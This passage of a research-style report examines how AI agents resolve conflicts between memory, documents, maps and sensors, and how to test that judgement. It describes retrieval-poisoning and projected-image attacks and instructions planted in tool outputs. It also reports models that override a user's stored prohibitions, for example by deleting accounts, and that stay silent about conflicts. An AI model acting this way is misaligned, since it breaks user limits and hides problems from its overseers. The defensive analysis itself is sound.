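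It is less clear that the gain comes from comparing expectations with results. The agent states its expectation when the result is already in its context, so it reconstructs a prediction instead of making one in advance. The routine also replaces a long history with a short summary. MEM1, a method that only summarises, scored 64.9% on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, which suggests that much of the gain from 52.8% to 70.8% could come from the summary.

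### Finding objects that have moved

More capable models revise their beliefs well when the task is to find changes and the evidence is easy to read. In *Theory of Space*, agents explored three connected rooms containing 12 objects. The researchers then moved or turned four of the objects, and the agents explored again to identify the changes, with their record of the first visit still available. One version of the test described each view in words, and the other showed images.

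| Measure | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for finding moved objects | 98.4 | 98.8 | 68.0 | 82.5 |
| Score for finding turned objects | 97.9 | 98.7 | 14.3 | 23.9 |
| Turned objects still given their old direction | 5.5% | 7.9% | 68.9% | 51.1% |
| Steps taken | 6.9 | 7.8 | 13.1 | 10.3 |
| Steps after seeing the last changed object | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 |

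The first two rows give F1 scores, which fall when an agent misses a change or reports one that didn't happen. With images, the agents did much worse and often kept exploring after they had seen every changed object.

The researchers also checked whether errors about an object's new position pointed back towards its old one. GPT-5.2's errors did, more strongly with images (34.7) than with text (12.5), on a scale where zero means no pull towards the old position.

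The figures for turned objects probably overstate inertia. During the first visit, GPT-5.2 correctly judged the direction of newly seen objects from images only 34% of the time, and Gemini 44%. An agent that cannot tell which way a chair faces has little reason to change its earlier answer, and this test cannot distinguish poor vision from a failure to revise.

Agents can also lose information that was correct. When the two models worked from images, their estimates for objects they had already seen stayed at least as accurate from one step to the next in only 56% to 65% of checks. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose written memory placed it in a bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. Its next update corrected the room but kept the error about the pot. Later the room became wrong again, and the claim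 about the pot became vague and then disappeared. The agent still had no record that the pot was empty, although losing the error may look like correcting it.

Belief inertia does not appear in every task. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked models as they proposed batches of candidates and received data on them. The models' beliefs changed most when the first data arrived, and the researchers ruled out that the models were entrenched in their prior beliefs. But in strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates drifted further from Bayes' rule as play went on. A test that covers only the first few observations could miss this drift.

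### When a new fact undermines an old memory

In the household tests, the observation directly contradicted what the agent believed, but in conversation people often mention a change without saying what it affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this second kind, set in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

The scenarios contain two types of conflict. In a *co-referential* conflict, both statements concern the same fact. For example, a user says they live in Seattle, then months later talks about arranging utilities at a newly rented flat in Portland. In a *propagated* conflict, a change in one fact undermines another. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and later mentions that they have broken a leg, so the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes for now.

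The researchers tested each scenario with three questions. For the cyclist, one asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes the old fact: "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" The third is an ordinary request for a commute plan for the week. In the table, the first number in each pair is for co-referential conflicts and the second for propagated ones.

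| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
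| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini and Qwen often recognised a change when the question drew attention to it, but were less likely to take it into account when handling an ordinary request. Propagated conflicts were harder for all four models.

The scores for false assumptions are harder to interpret because the question restates the old fact in the present tense. It is also the latest message, so a model could reasonably treat it as new evidence that the user is cycling again. Some scenarios are also debatable. In one, the user finds a bark scorpion in a boot, which is supposed to show that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be travelling. The ordinary requests are a better guide to practical performance because they don't restate the old fact.

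LightMem is a program that stores and retrieves an assistant's memories. For ordinary requests, it retrieved the new information 68% of the time, but the assistant still failed in 79% of those cases. The problem began at storage, when LightMem recalled three existing entries to compare with the new information. These included the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update. The old and new versions then both stayed in memory.

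As soon as new information arrives, Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMem, decides whether older entries are still valid. It also checks related topics, so a report of an injury can lead it to re-evaluate a commuting habit. CUPMem greatly improved GPT-4o mini's responses to direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests, however, the model still failed more often than it succeeded, so marking a memory as outdated does not ensure that the assistant's advice reflects the change.

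### Memory against a written procedure

An agent's memory may also contradict its developer's current procedures. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* tested this with 52 scenarios. In one, the agent's memory records that all of a user's software releases have gone to one server, but the procedure file names a new server and lists the old one as deprecated. The user's only instruction is to start the release. The table shows how often three models followed the procedure, among runs with a clear outcome.

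| Type of conflict | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as a server address | 52% | 81% | 88% |
| Steps for a task | 48% | 84% | 94% |
| Format of the answer | 39% | 32% | 87% |
| Permission to act | 77% | 97% | 28% |

The order of the two texts affected which one the models followed, even though it gave no information about which was current. When the researchers moved the procedure closer to the user's request, all three models followed it more often in conflicts over facts and steps, by 6 to 28 percentage points.

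The models also told the user nothing about the conflict in 89% of all 1,383 runs. When they acted by calling a tool, 98.8% of their responses contained no text. Each test covered a single response, so some models might have mentioned the conflict in a later message, but by then the software could already have gone to the wrong server.

Adding a rule that procedures take absolute precedence helped the two larger models use current facts. But it also made GPT-OSS much more likely to take actions that the user's stored instructions prohibited, such as deleting accounts. The share of permission conflicts in which it followed the procedure rose from 28% to 90%. A user's prohibition does not become out of date because a procedure contradicts it, so the benchmark records which source a model followed without scoring the choice as right or wrong.

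### Changes that nobody mentions

In most of these tests, the evidence of a change was already in the agent's context. A person who asks for recommendations usually doesn't provide such evidence, so the agent has to think to check whether its suggestions are still valid.

*BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether eight frontier models notice that their knowledge is out of date, using deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026. It used direct and indirect questions about each event. For the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March, the direct question was whether he was alive. The indirect question, which did not name him, was which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a new book. Hoare would have been an obvious choice before his death, and an answer failed if it recommended him.

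The direct question shows whether the agent can find the news, so a lower score on the indirect request cannot be explained only by the news being hard to find. To rule out answers that left the person out by chance, the researchers ran each indirect request three times with search turned off and kept it only if the agent recommended the person every time. All the events also happened after the models' reported training cutoffs, where developers had published them. Without search, an agent would therefore be expected to fail nearly every remaining request. If it left the person out with search on, it probably did so because it had found the news.

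The table shows the percentage of correct answers about deaths for the six models the researchers tested with the developers' own search tools. "Effort" is the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Direct, low effort | Indirect, low effort | Direct, high effort | Indirect, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0 | 57.5 | 100 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 54.0 | 100 | 87.5 |
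| Qwen3.7-Max | 21.0 | 30.0 | 100 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.0 | 58.5 | 96.5 | 69.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.0 | 58.5 | 98.5 | 64.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 85.0 | 32.5 | 86.0 | 34.5 |

The median drop from direct to indirect questions was 40.5 points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. For people who had left office, the median drop was 18.7 points at low effort and 15.0 at high effort. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check who holds an office more readily because officeholders change routinely.

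These failure rates cover only requests where the person was an obvious choice for the model being tested, not recommendations in general. That filter kept 935 of 10,390 candidate requests about deaths for Claude and 3,092 for Gemini. The models answered different sets of requests, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Why the agents missed the news

Phukan and colleagues gave all eight models the same search tool and recorded every query. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort for which they obtained results, at least 75% of the failures involving deaths came from agents that never ran a search that could have revealed the death. Some did not search at all, while others looked up a different part of the request. For example, Qwen3.7-Max searched for David Hockney's iPad landscapes and recommended commissioning a new one from him, although he had died in June.

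With this tool, Claude didn't search at all for 68% of the requests about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right almost 80% of the time, about as often as the other models. More effort helped mainly by making agents check. Among the seven models with results at both levels, it reduced failures without a relevant search by an average of 28.9 points and raised accuracy by 28.1.

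The instructions in these tests included the current date and the model's training cutoff, and told the model to search whenever a fact might have changed since the cutoff. Even with these instructions and access to current information, the agents often did not check.

A search can also return outdated evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro checked whether the hot-rod builder Ed Iskenderian was alive, but included "2025" in its query. The results described his 103rd and 104th birthdays, and the agent recommended him as a living legend months after he died in February 2026. Claude searched for current Indian chief ministers and found an undated government page that still listed Mamata Banerjee, who had left office.

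Other agents found the news but ignored it. GLM-5.1 retrieved an article headed "Cal Quarterback Great Craig Morton Dies at 83" and still recommended Morton as a strong candidate to lead a museum's selection process, so more searching would not have prevented the mistake.

### Which facts are worth checking?

Phukan and colleagues argue that an agent deciding whether to check a fact should consider how much its answer depends on that fact, as well as how often the fact changes. An agent that considered only how often facts change would rarely check whether someone had died. The risk of suggesting someone who has died also grows with the number of people suggested. If each of five elderly candidates has a 3% chance of having died since the model's training ended, the chance that at least one has died is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, which is high enough to justify a few quick searches before someone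 sends out invitations.

Checking everything would take a lot of work. The assumption that a recommended person is alive usually goes unstated, so the agent first has to identify it. The agent then has to repeat the check for every candidate, including any replacements.

Some changes affect an answer without making any of its assumptions false. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where to go on safari next month. A drought may have driven the animals away from a popular reserve that is still open. An agent that checks only whether the reserve is open may still recommend the wrong place.

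## When should an agent follow the reference against what it sees?

An agent that recommends a dead candidate or drives past a road closure relies too much on old information. But sometimes an agent's own observation is the weaker source, and then the agent should follow the reference. Student pilots learn to trust their instruments over their senses because an aircraft in cloud can feel level while it is banking.

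In clear weather, a pilot keeps the aircraft level mainly by looking at the horizon. Without a visible horizon, the inner ear has more influence. Duran's *Spatial Disorientation*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide, explains why the inner ear misleads. Its fluid-filled canals detect changes in rotation, so after 10 to 20 seconds in a steady turn the pilot may no longer feel the turn. The canals also miss any rotation slower than about 2 degrees a second, so an aircraft rolling at 1.5 degrees a second could reach a 30-degree bank in 20 seconds without the pilot feeling it. When the pilot then sees the bank on the instruments, they can start to feel, falsely, that they are leaning the other way, and the feeling can last a long time.

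Duran advises pilots to steer by the instruments and wait for the feeling to fade. The pilots' association AOPA cites an FAA handbook that calls judgements based on bodily sensation "frequently false". The FAA safety leaflet *Spatial Disorientation* (2022) reports that such disorientation may come before many accidents in non-airline flying, particularly at night or in poor visibility.

A pilot is almost as likely to feel level in a slow turn as in level flight, so by Bayes' rule the feeling is weak evidence of level flight, however vivid it is. Compromise doesn't help either. If the instruments show level wings and the pilot feels a 20-degree lean, correcting for half the lean would put the aircraft into a 10-degree bank. *Treatment of Spatial Disorientation*, an army training text, tells pilots not to fly by the instruments and the outside view at the same time, to delay instinctive actions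 until they have checked, and to hand control to the other pilot if there is one. Handing over works because two pilots seldom become disoriented at the same moment.

A cockpit instrument measures what the aircraft is doing now, whereas a map records how a road looked on the day of the survey, so this training does not show that records are better than observations. Instruments also fail. The FAA's *Spatial Disorientation*, an undated article with the same title, gives the example of a fault in the vacuum system that drives some of them. So pilots learn to trust whichever source is more reliable in the current conditions, and to check the instruments against each other.

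### Broken legs and false exceptions

The psychologist Paul Meehl described an example of when to override a reliable source in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would still rely on the formula, because someone with a newly broken leg almost certainly won't go and the formula could not take the injury into account.

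Cones across a lane are like the broken leg in Meehl's example, since the surveyors who made the road map could not have recorded cones placed after they left. The comparison depends on the car having identified the cones correctly, whereas in Meehl's example a doctor vouches for the injury.

People also tend to see exceptions where there are none. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed research that compared experts with simple statistical rules. In one study, a rule correctly identified 83% of new cases of progressive brain dysfunction from test results. Inexperienced clinicians scored 63% with the same data, and experienced ones 58%. When the researchers also gave them the rule's answers, the inexperienced group improved to 68% and the experienced group to 75%, still below the 83% they would have scored by copying the rule every time. The review concluded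 that clinicians make too many exceptions, so their mistaken changes outnumber the correct ones.

Later research mostly agrees. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which cites an analysis of 136 studies. At most 5% of them found clinicians' informal judgement more accurate than a statistical method, though many found little difference.

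The clinicians in the brain study had no facts beyond those given to the rule, so we can infer little from their results about an agent that clearly sees something new. The new cases also resembled the ones used to build the rule, an advantage that an old map no longer has. But the research is a good reason to set a high standard for overrides. A developer could list in advance the facts that justify one, such as a barrier across the lane, so that an agent does not override the reference for every slight mismatch.

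### Does an authority's judgement replace other evidence?

Philosophers disagree about the similar question of how a layperson should respond to an expert. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces their other reasons on the question, which is called *preemption*. The opposing view is that the person should add the authority's belief to their other evidence, though it may carry a lot of weight.

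Jäger's survey *Epistemic Authority* (2022) explains that the main argument for preemption is about track records. If an expert is right more often than a layperson, a layperson who always copies the expert will be right as often as the expert. One who mixes in their own weaker judgement will do worse, as the clinicians did. Jäger objects that the layperson may have a good reason that the expert lacks.

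A certified map that the agent knows is old tests both views. In the lane example, with the same camera software, the map shows every lane as open and after 30 days is wrong about 5.9% of lanes, while the camera is wrong about 1.5%. Zagzebski's condition for treating a source as an authority is that believing it is more likely to lead to the truth than working out the answer oneself. The old map fails this condition, so preemption does not require the car to follow it.

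Jäger makes the same point about time. A doctor whose advice used to be sound loses authority once they recommend 4,000 pills a day. Likewise, a certified map can lose its authority as it ages.

Preemption does worse when the map is new. A one-day-old map is wrong about 0.3% of lanes and the camera about 1.0%, so under preemption the map becomes the authority and the car ignores the camera. This would do no harm if the car only had to answer "open" or "closed", because the lane is probably open whatever the camera software reports. But the car has to choose a speed, which depends on how likely the lane is to be closed, and the earlier calculation showed that a "closed" report should still make it slow down. If entering a closed lane is again 100 times as bad as a needless slowdown, the average loss is 0.30 for a car that ignores its camera and 0.04 for one that combines the camera's evidence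 with the map's.

Adding evidence also helps when the sources agree, as when a "clear" report supports the map. Jäger describes Dormandy's general version of this argument, which uses probability theory to show that an authority's belief plus an independent reason can support a claim better than the belief alone.

Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption, make an exception for things a layperson can check as well as the expert can. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear evening and cannot see it. They accept that the layperson may use this evidence, because the question no longer needs an astronomer. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would also lose authority if the layperson looked up and saw the comet. The exception would let a car use a camera that is at least as reliable as its map, but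 it would not cover the one-day-old map, where the camera is less reliable than the map but still useful.

The case for replacement is stronger when the authority has probably already considered the agent's evidence. A doctor who has examined a patient knows about the symptoms the patient noticed, so a patient who adds them to the doctor's diagnosis may count them twice. The case is also strong when the agent's evidence is almost worthless, like a pilot's sense of balance in cloud, or when the agent weighs evidence badly. None of this applies to a good camera image of cones that appeared after the survey. *To preempt or not to preempt* also concludes that neither always adding nor always replacing is the right general policy.

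An agent can sometimes reject an authority without matching its expertise. Jäger lists grounds for doing so that Grundmann proposed, including disagreement among authorities, errors of logic, and consequences that another field shows to be false. An agent could check whether a second database disagrees or a record contradicts itself. A strange answer is not enough on its own, because some outrageous expert judgements are true, as *Preemptive Authority* points out.

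### Sources with the right to decide

Some sources change the facts instead of reporting them. *Raz and His Critics* (Craig, 2009), a thesis on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, distinguishes being "an authority" on a subject from being "in authority". A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something because the doctor is an authority on illness. A police officer is in authority, so people have a reason to do what the officer orders because of who gave the order. In Raz's account, an order can exclude some of a person's other reasons from the decision without showing that those reasons were weak.

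One purpose of such orders is to coordinate people. When an officer directs traffic against the lights, this works only if drivers stop weighing the officer's signals against the green light.

A posted speed limit has a similar role. If a new sign shows 30 and the map shows 50, the sign normally sets the limit, and the map only records what it used to be. The car has to check that it has read the sign correctly, that the sign is genuine, and that it applies to the car's lane, but it doesn't have to compare the accuracy of the sign and the map. Templeton's proposed law would make the government's database, instead of the sign, legally binding for robots.

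An officer can decide whether a car may go, but the car's sensors are better evidence of whether the way is clear. If an officer waves a car forward while a child is in front of it, the car should wait. A clear road is not permission to go, so a car that loses sight of an officer, as in one of Waymo's November recalls, should keep obeying the officer's last signal.

Jäger also notes that a person can obey an official without thinking the order is right, but cannot believe an expert without trusting what the expert says. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, gave no reasons and took off. Bocheński eventually followed, and he could fly the instructor's route while still believing his own was better.

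### Instructions inside documents and tool returns

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, makes a similar distinction by ranking instructions by their source. Its fixed rules come first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, instructions from developers, instructions from users, and guidelines that context can override. Tool outputs, quoted text and images have "No Authority", so a model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to them.

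An earlier version told models to treat such instructions as "information rather than instructions", a line that thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes with approval. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes the same approach. On factual matters, it says Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites.

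A document can be reliable even if it has no authority to instruct the agent. Suppose an agent fetches a web page that contains a server's new address and an instruction to delete the old server. The address is evidence, which may be good or bad. The instruction has no authority, even if everything else on the page is accurate.

The instruction files of coding agents can contain both rules and descriptions. If a user tells an agent to follow the project's file, a rule such as "use print for messages" gains authority. A line that gives the version of React is still only a description, so the agent should believe the code if the two disagree. The ranking does not help with a line that could be either, so the agent may have to ask. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the document.

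### When someone tampers with a source

Any fixed rule about which source to trust also reveals to an attacker which source to alter. If an agent always prefers documents to its own knowledge, for example, the attacker can plant a document.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false passages for each target question to a collection of about 2.7 million texts. Google's PaLM 2 model then gave the attackers' chosen answer to 97% of those questions. The search program fetched only a few passages for each question, so the planted ones could easily outnumber the genuine ones despite the size of the collection. Newer models may resist better, but the result is a reason not to rely on a collection's size for protection.

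On another collection, fetching 50 passages instead of five reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 41%, because the planted passages then made up at most a tenth of what the model read. Rewording the question helped much less. An attacker could also plant more passages, so an agent should count how many separate publishers support an answer. Five passages by one attacker are no better evidence than one, and copies of a database entry likewise add nothing to the original.

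A rule that always favours sensors has the opposite weakness. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested driver-assistance systems with projected images of people and road signs. A Tesla slowed down for a projected pedestrian, although its radar had no solid object to detect. The researchers suggested that the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, treating an object as real even if only the camera detected it. This policy makes sense when false detections are accidental, but an attacker can exploit it by projecting an image to make a car stop.

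Their remedy used four small neural networks to examine a suspected sign's reflected light, surface, surroundings and apparent depth. A fifth network combined the results and distinguished real signs from projected ones with a true-positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives. The four checks were not fully independent, because they all used the camera image, but a projection that looked right in one respect usually looked wrong in another.

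Tampering is hard to include in an estimate of reliability because attackers choose the time and place, and an average is a poor guide to the cases they choose. If attackers faked a closure in one of every 1,000 open lanes, the camera's false-alarm rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.1%, and its likelihood ratio would fall only from 90 to 82. When a mistake would be serious, the agent should look for a source that the attacker would have had to alter separately. A car could compare its camera with a laser scanner or a road authority's closure notice, and a research agent could check a web page against the official record that the page describes.

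### What to do before the conflict is settled

An agent often does not have to choose between its sources straight away. A car can slow down even if the lane is probably open, because slowing needs little evidence to justify it. A software agent can save a draft or work on a copy. OpenAI asks its models to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a similar point about agents that must fill in missing details themselves.

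Waiting is not always safe. A pilot cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. The agent then needs a safe action it can continue while it looks again, such as flying level by the instruments or moving gradually to a lane that both sources show as open.

If checking again does not settle the matter, the agent can ask. The *Model Spec* recommends clarifying questions when the right action depends on assumptions about what the user wants. A question about whether a server still exists should go to someone who can check, and a question about whether the agent may delete it should go to someone entitled to decide. The agent should also give both conflicting answers and their sources. In the software release described earlier, it could tell the user that its memory and the procedure file name different servers, and ask which to use before it starts. People who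 are asked constantly would soon start approving requests without reading them, so the agent should ask only when the answer would change what it does and a mistake would be serious.

The agent should report the conflict even when it is confident about which source is right. Duran advises disoriented pilots to tell air traffic control what they are experiencing, so that somebody with other information can help. A useful report about a map would include the disputed entry and its date, what the car observed and when, and what the car did next, so that an engineer can work out whether the map is out of date or the camera is faulty.

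Changing a shared record requires stronger evidence than acting on a suspicion does. With a 30-day-old map, a "closed" report is ample reason for the car to avoid the lane, but the report still has a 15% chance of being wrong. If the car wrongly deleted the lane from the fleet's map, it would also remove the entry that could have exposed the error.

The car can instead add a dated, unconfirmed warning to the entry without changing the entry. The warning can go out at once, because a false one would do little more than slow later cars down. Those cars can then check the road and report what they find. Each report should state whether it rests on a new observation, because repeating a warning doesn't confirm it. Whoever maintains the map should also give the warning an expiry date, since the road crew may remove the cones that evening.

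## How can appropriate deference be measured?

An agent should follow a reference in some conflicts and reject it in others, so a test of its judgement needs both kinds. Many of the experiments described so far include only one, so a model can get a perfect score without telling good references from bad ones. It can ignore every document when all of them are false, or copy every document when the researchers count them all as the newer truth, as Longpre and colleagues did.

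### The four outcomes

Suppose a conflict has two possible answers, one from the reference and one from the agent's other evidence, and exactly one of them is right. There are then four possible outcomes:

| | Reference is right | Reference is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows it | Appropriate deference | Overreliance |
| Agent rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Researchers who study how people take advice from AI use the same division. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures this with two ratios, using only cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI system. The first is how often people switched to the system's answer when it was right and they were wrong. The second is how often they kept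 their own answer when they were right and the system was wrong. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies have often examined the two separately, although appropriate reliance requires both.

Now take a test of AI models with 100 conflicts in which the reference is right and 100 in which it is wrong.

| | Follows right references | Follows wrong references | Correct answers | Accuracy |
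|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 90 + 20 = 110 | 55% |
| Model B | 75 | 20 | 75 + 80 = 155 | 77.5% |

If the test included only the first 100 conflicts, A would beat B by 90 to 75. B would win by 80 to 20 on the second 100 alone, but a model that always rejected the reference would beat both. Across all 200, A scores 55%, barely better than the 50% it would get by always following the reference.

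### Sensitivity and bias

Two models can also have similar accuracy while making opposite errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, a test of whether a model calls a tool when it should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini scored 65% and 64%, averaged over cases where a call was right and cases where it was wrong. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model needs to call the tool more often, as Gemma does, or less often, as Phi does.

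Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two problems. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a model tells right references from wrong ones. *Bias*, or the criterion c, measures how ready it is to follow references in general. If H is the share of right references it follows and F the share of wrong ones, then

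d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. For the two models this gives

A: d′ = 1.282 − 0.842 = 0.44

B: d′ = 0.674 − (−0.842) = 1.52

A model that follows right and wrong references equally often has a d′ of zero, regardless of how often it follows them. A has a bias of −1.06, which means a strong tendency to follow references, and B has a bias of +0.08, which is almost neutral.

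The theory assumes that a model follows a reference when the evidence for it passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model follow more references, both right and wrong, but leaves d′ unchanged. If B's threshold were low enough for it to follow 90 of the right references, as A does, it would follow about 41 of the wrong ones, compared with A's 80.

A change in bias can look like better judgement. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices, such as demands for payment, and a genuine counterpart for each. A warning about misinformation cut the share of false notices that Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of genuine ones from 89% to 48%. By the formula above, d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, so the warning made the model more reluctant to act but no better at choosing when to act.

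Bias can also come from the wording of a test. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question so that "No" meant the model should use the tool. In four models, nearly all the apparent caution was a preference for answering "No".

### When the reference is usually right

Now suppose the reference is right in 95% of 2,000 conflicts, so it is right 1,900 times and wrong 100 times. Model A rejects 190 right references and follows 80 wrong ones, for 270 errors and a score of 86.5%. Model B rejects 475 right references and follows 20 wrong ones, for 495 errors and a score of 75.25%. A is now ahead, although neither model has changed. Always following the reference would score 95%, higher than either model.

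In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) prove a general version of this. If a model's way of choosing is fixed, its score changes linearly with the share of references that are right. As that share goes from 0% to 100%, A's score rises from 20% to 90% and B's falls from 80% to 75%. The two scores are equal when 80% of references are right. An accuracy figure therefore depends on the mix of cases in the test as well as on the model.

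A test should therefore contain similar numbers of both kinds of conflict and report the two rates separately. A developer can then weight each rate by how often that kind of conflict is expected in practice. If the test copied the real mix instead, a set of 200 conflicts would include only ten wrong references, too few for a good estimate of overreliance.

One error may also do more harm than the other. If following a wrong reference is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, A's total harm over the 2,000 conflicts is 190 + 10 × 80 = 990, and B's is 475 + 10 × 20 = 675. B does less harm than A whenever following a wrong reference is more than 4.75 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

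Rejecting a right reference can be nearly harmless if the agent can find the answer another way. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.1 received a right hint and a wrong hint for each of 500 maths problems. With four self-correction methods, the model accepted every right hint and between 8% and 11% of the wrong ones. With a fifth, which checks the reasoning process, it accepted no wrong hints but rejected 12% of the right ones. The fifth method does slightly worse than the others if both errors count equally, but it had the highest overall accuracy (90.5%, compared with 84% to 86%) because the model worked out the answer itself after rejecting a hint.

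An agent that knows how reliable a source is should adjust its bias to match. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether texts were written by AI, and told them that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. In 48 of 72 comparisons, the model was more inclined to answer "AI" when told the higher figure. In the other 24, it gave nearly every text the same answer whichever figure it was told. Base models gave the stated share too little weight, and further training made five of six model families give it too much.

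### Results when either source may be right

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked models every question twice, once with a correct passage and once with an incorrect one, and averaged the two accuracies. They found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B all relied too heavily on the passages.

Pham and Tran built a larger test called GRACE from questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database. They changed only the facts supplied with each question, which were right, missing a necessary link, wrong, or a mixture of right and wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining counts as zero.

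None of the 13 existing methods tested did well both when the supplied facts were right and when they were wrong. With the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B model, methods that followed the supplied facts or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right, but −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Two methods that started from the model's memory avoided most of that loss, but scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were right.

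The AdaCAD method gives the supplied facts more weight the more they change the model's prediction. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored higher than any other method when the facts were right. But when the facts were wrong and the model could have answered correctly without them, AdaCAD answered wrongly 70% of the time, compared with 20% for a plain prompt. It gave wrong facts almost the same weight whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). The size of a disagreement does not show which source is wrong, and the same is true of a surprising reading in a Kalman filter.

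*When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) introduced CMC-Bench, which has 3,768 cases based on charts and exam questions. In each case, the image, the text, both or neither may be right. Four open models lost between 17 and 46 percentage points of accuracy when the image and text conflicted. *CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested other models on 1,132 of the cases. The table shows the percentages of correct responses.

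| Model | Both right | Only text right | Only image right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 91.2 | 44.5 | 88.3 |
| Gemma-26B | 95.2 | 91.0 | 43.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.8 | 89.5 | 41.8 | 85.0 |

A test in which the text was always right would make all three models look reliable. The last column also makes the models look better than they are, because it counts a response as correct when the model invents an answer that matches neither source, as well as when it abstains.

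### What models say and what they do

Models often fail to correct errors that they can recognise. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented 300 false claims to eight models, first alone and then inside routine tasks. The table shows how often five of the models corrected the claims.

| Model | Claim alone | Claim inside a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
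| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The task instructions also discouraged unrequested comments, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, asking models only whether a claim is true would greatly overestimate how often they correct users.

Kanaan and colleagues found a similar gap in actions. They had models rate a notice's credibility from one to seven before asking them to act on it. The models still carried out between 27% and 99% of the false requests that they had rated three or lower. When the researchers left out the rating step, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points. Asking for a rating had made the models more careful, so a test that includes this step doesn't measure how they behave without it.

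### Rules for designing a test

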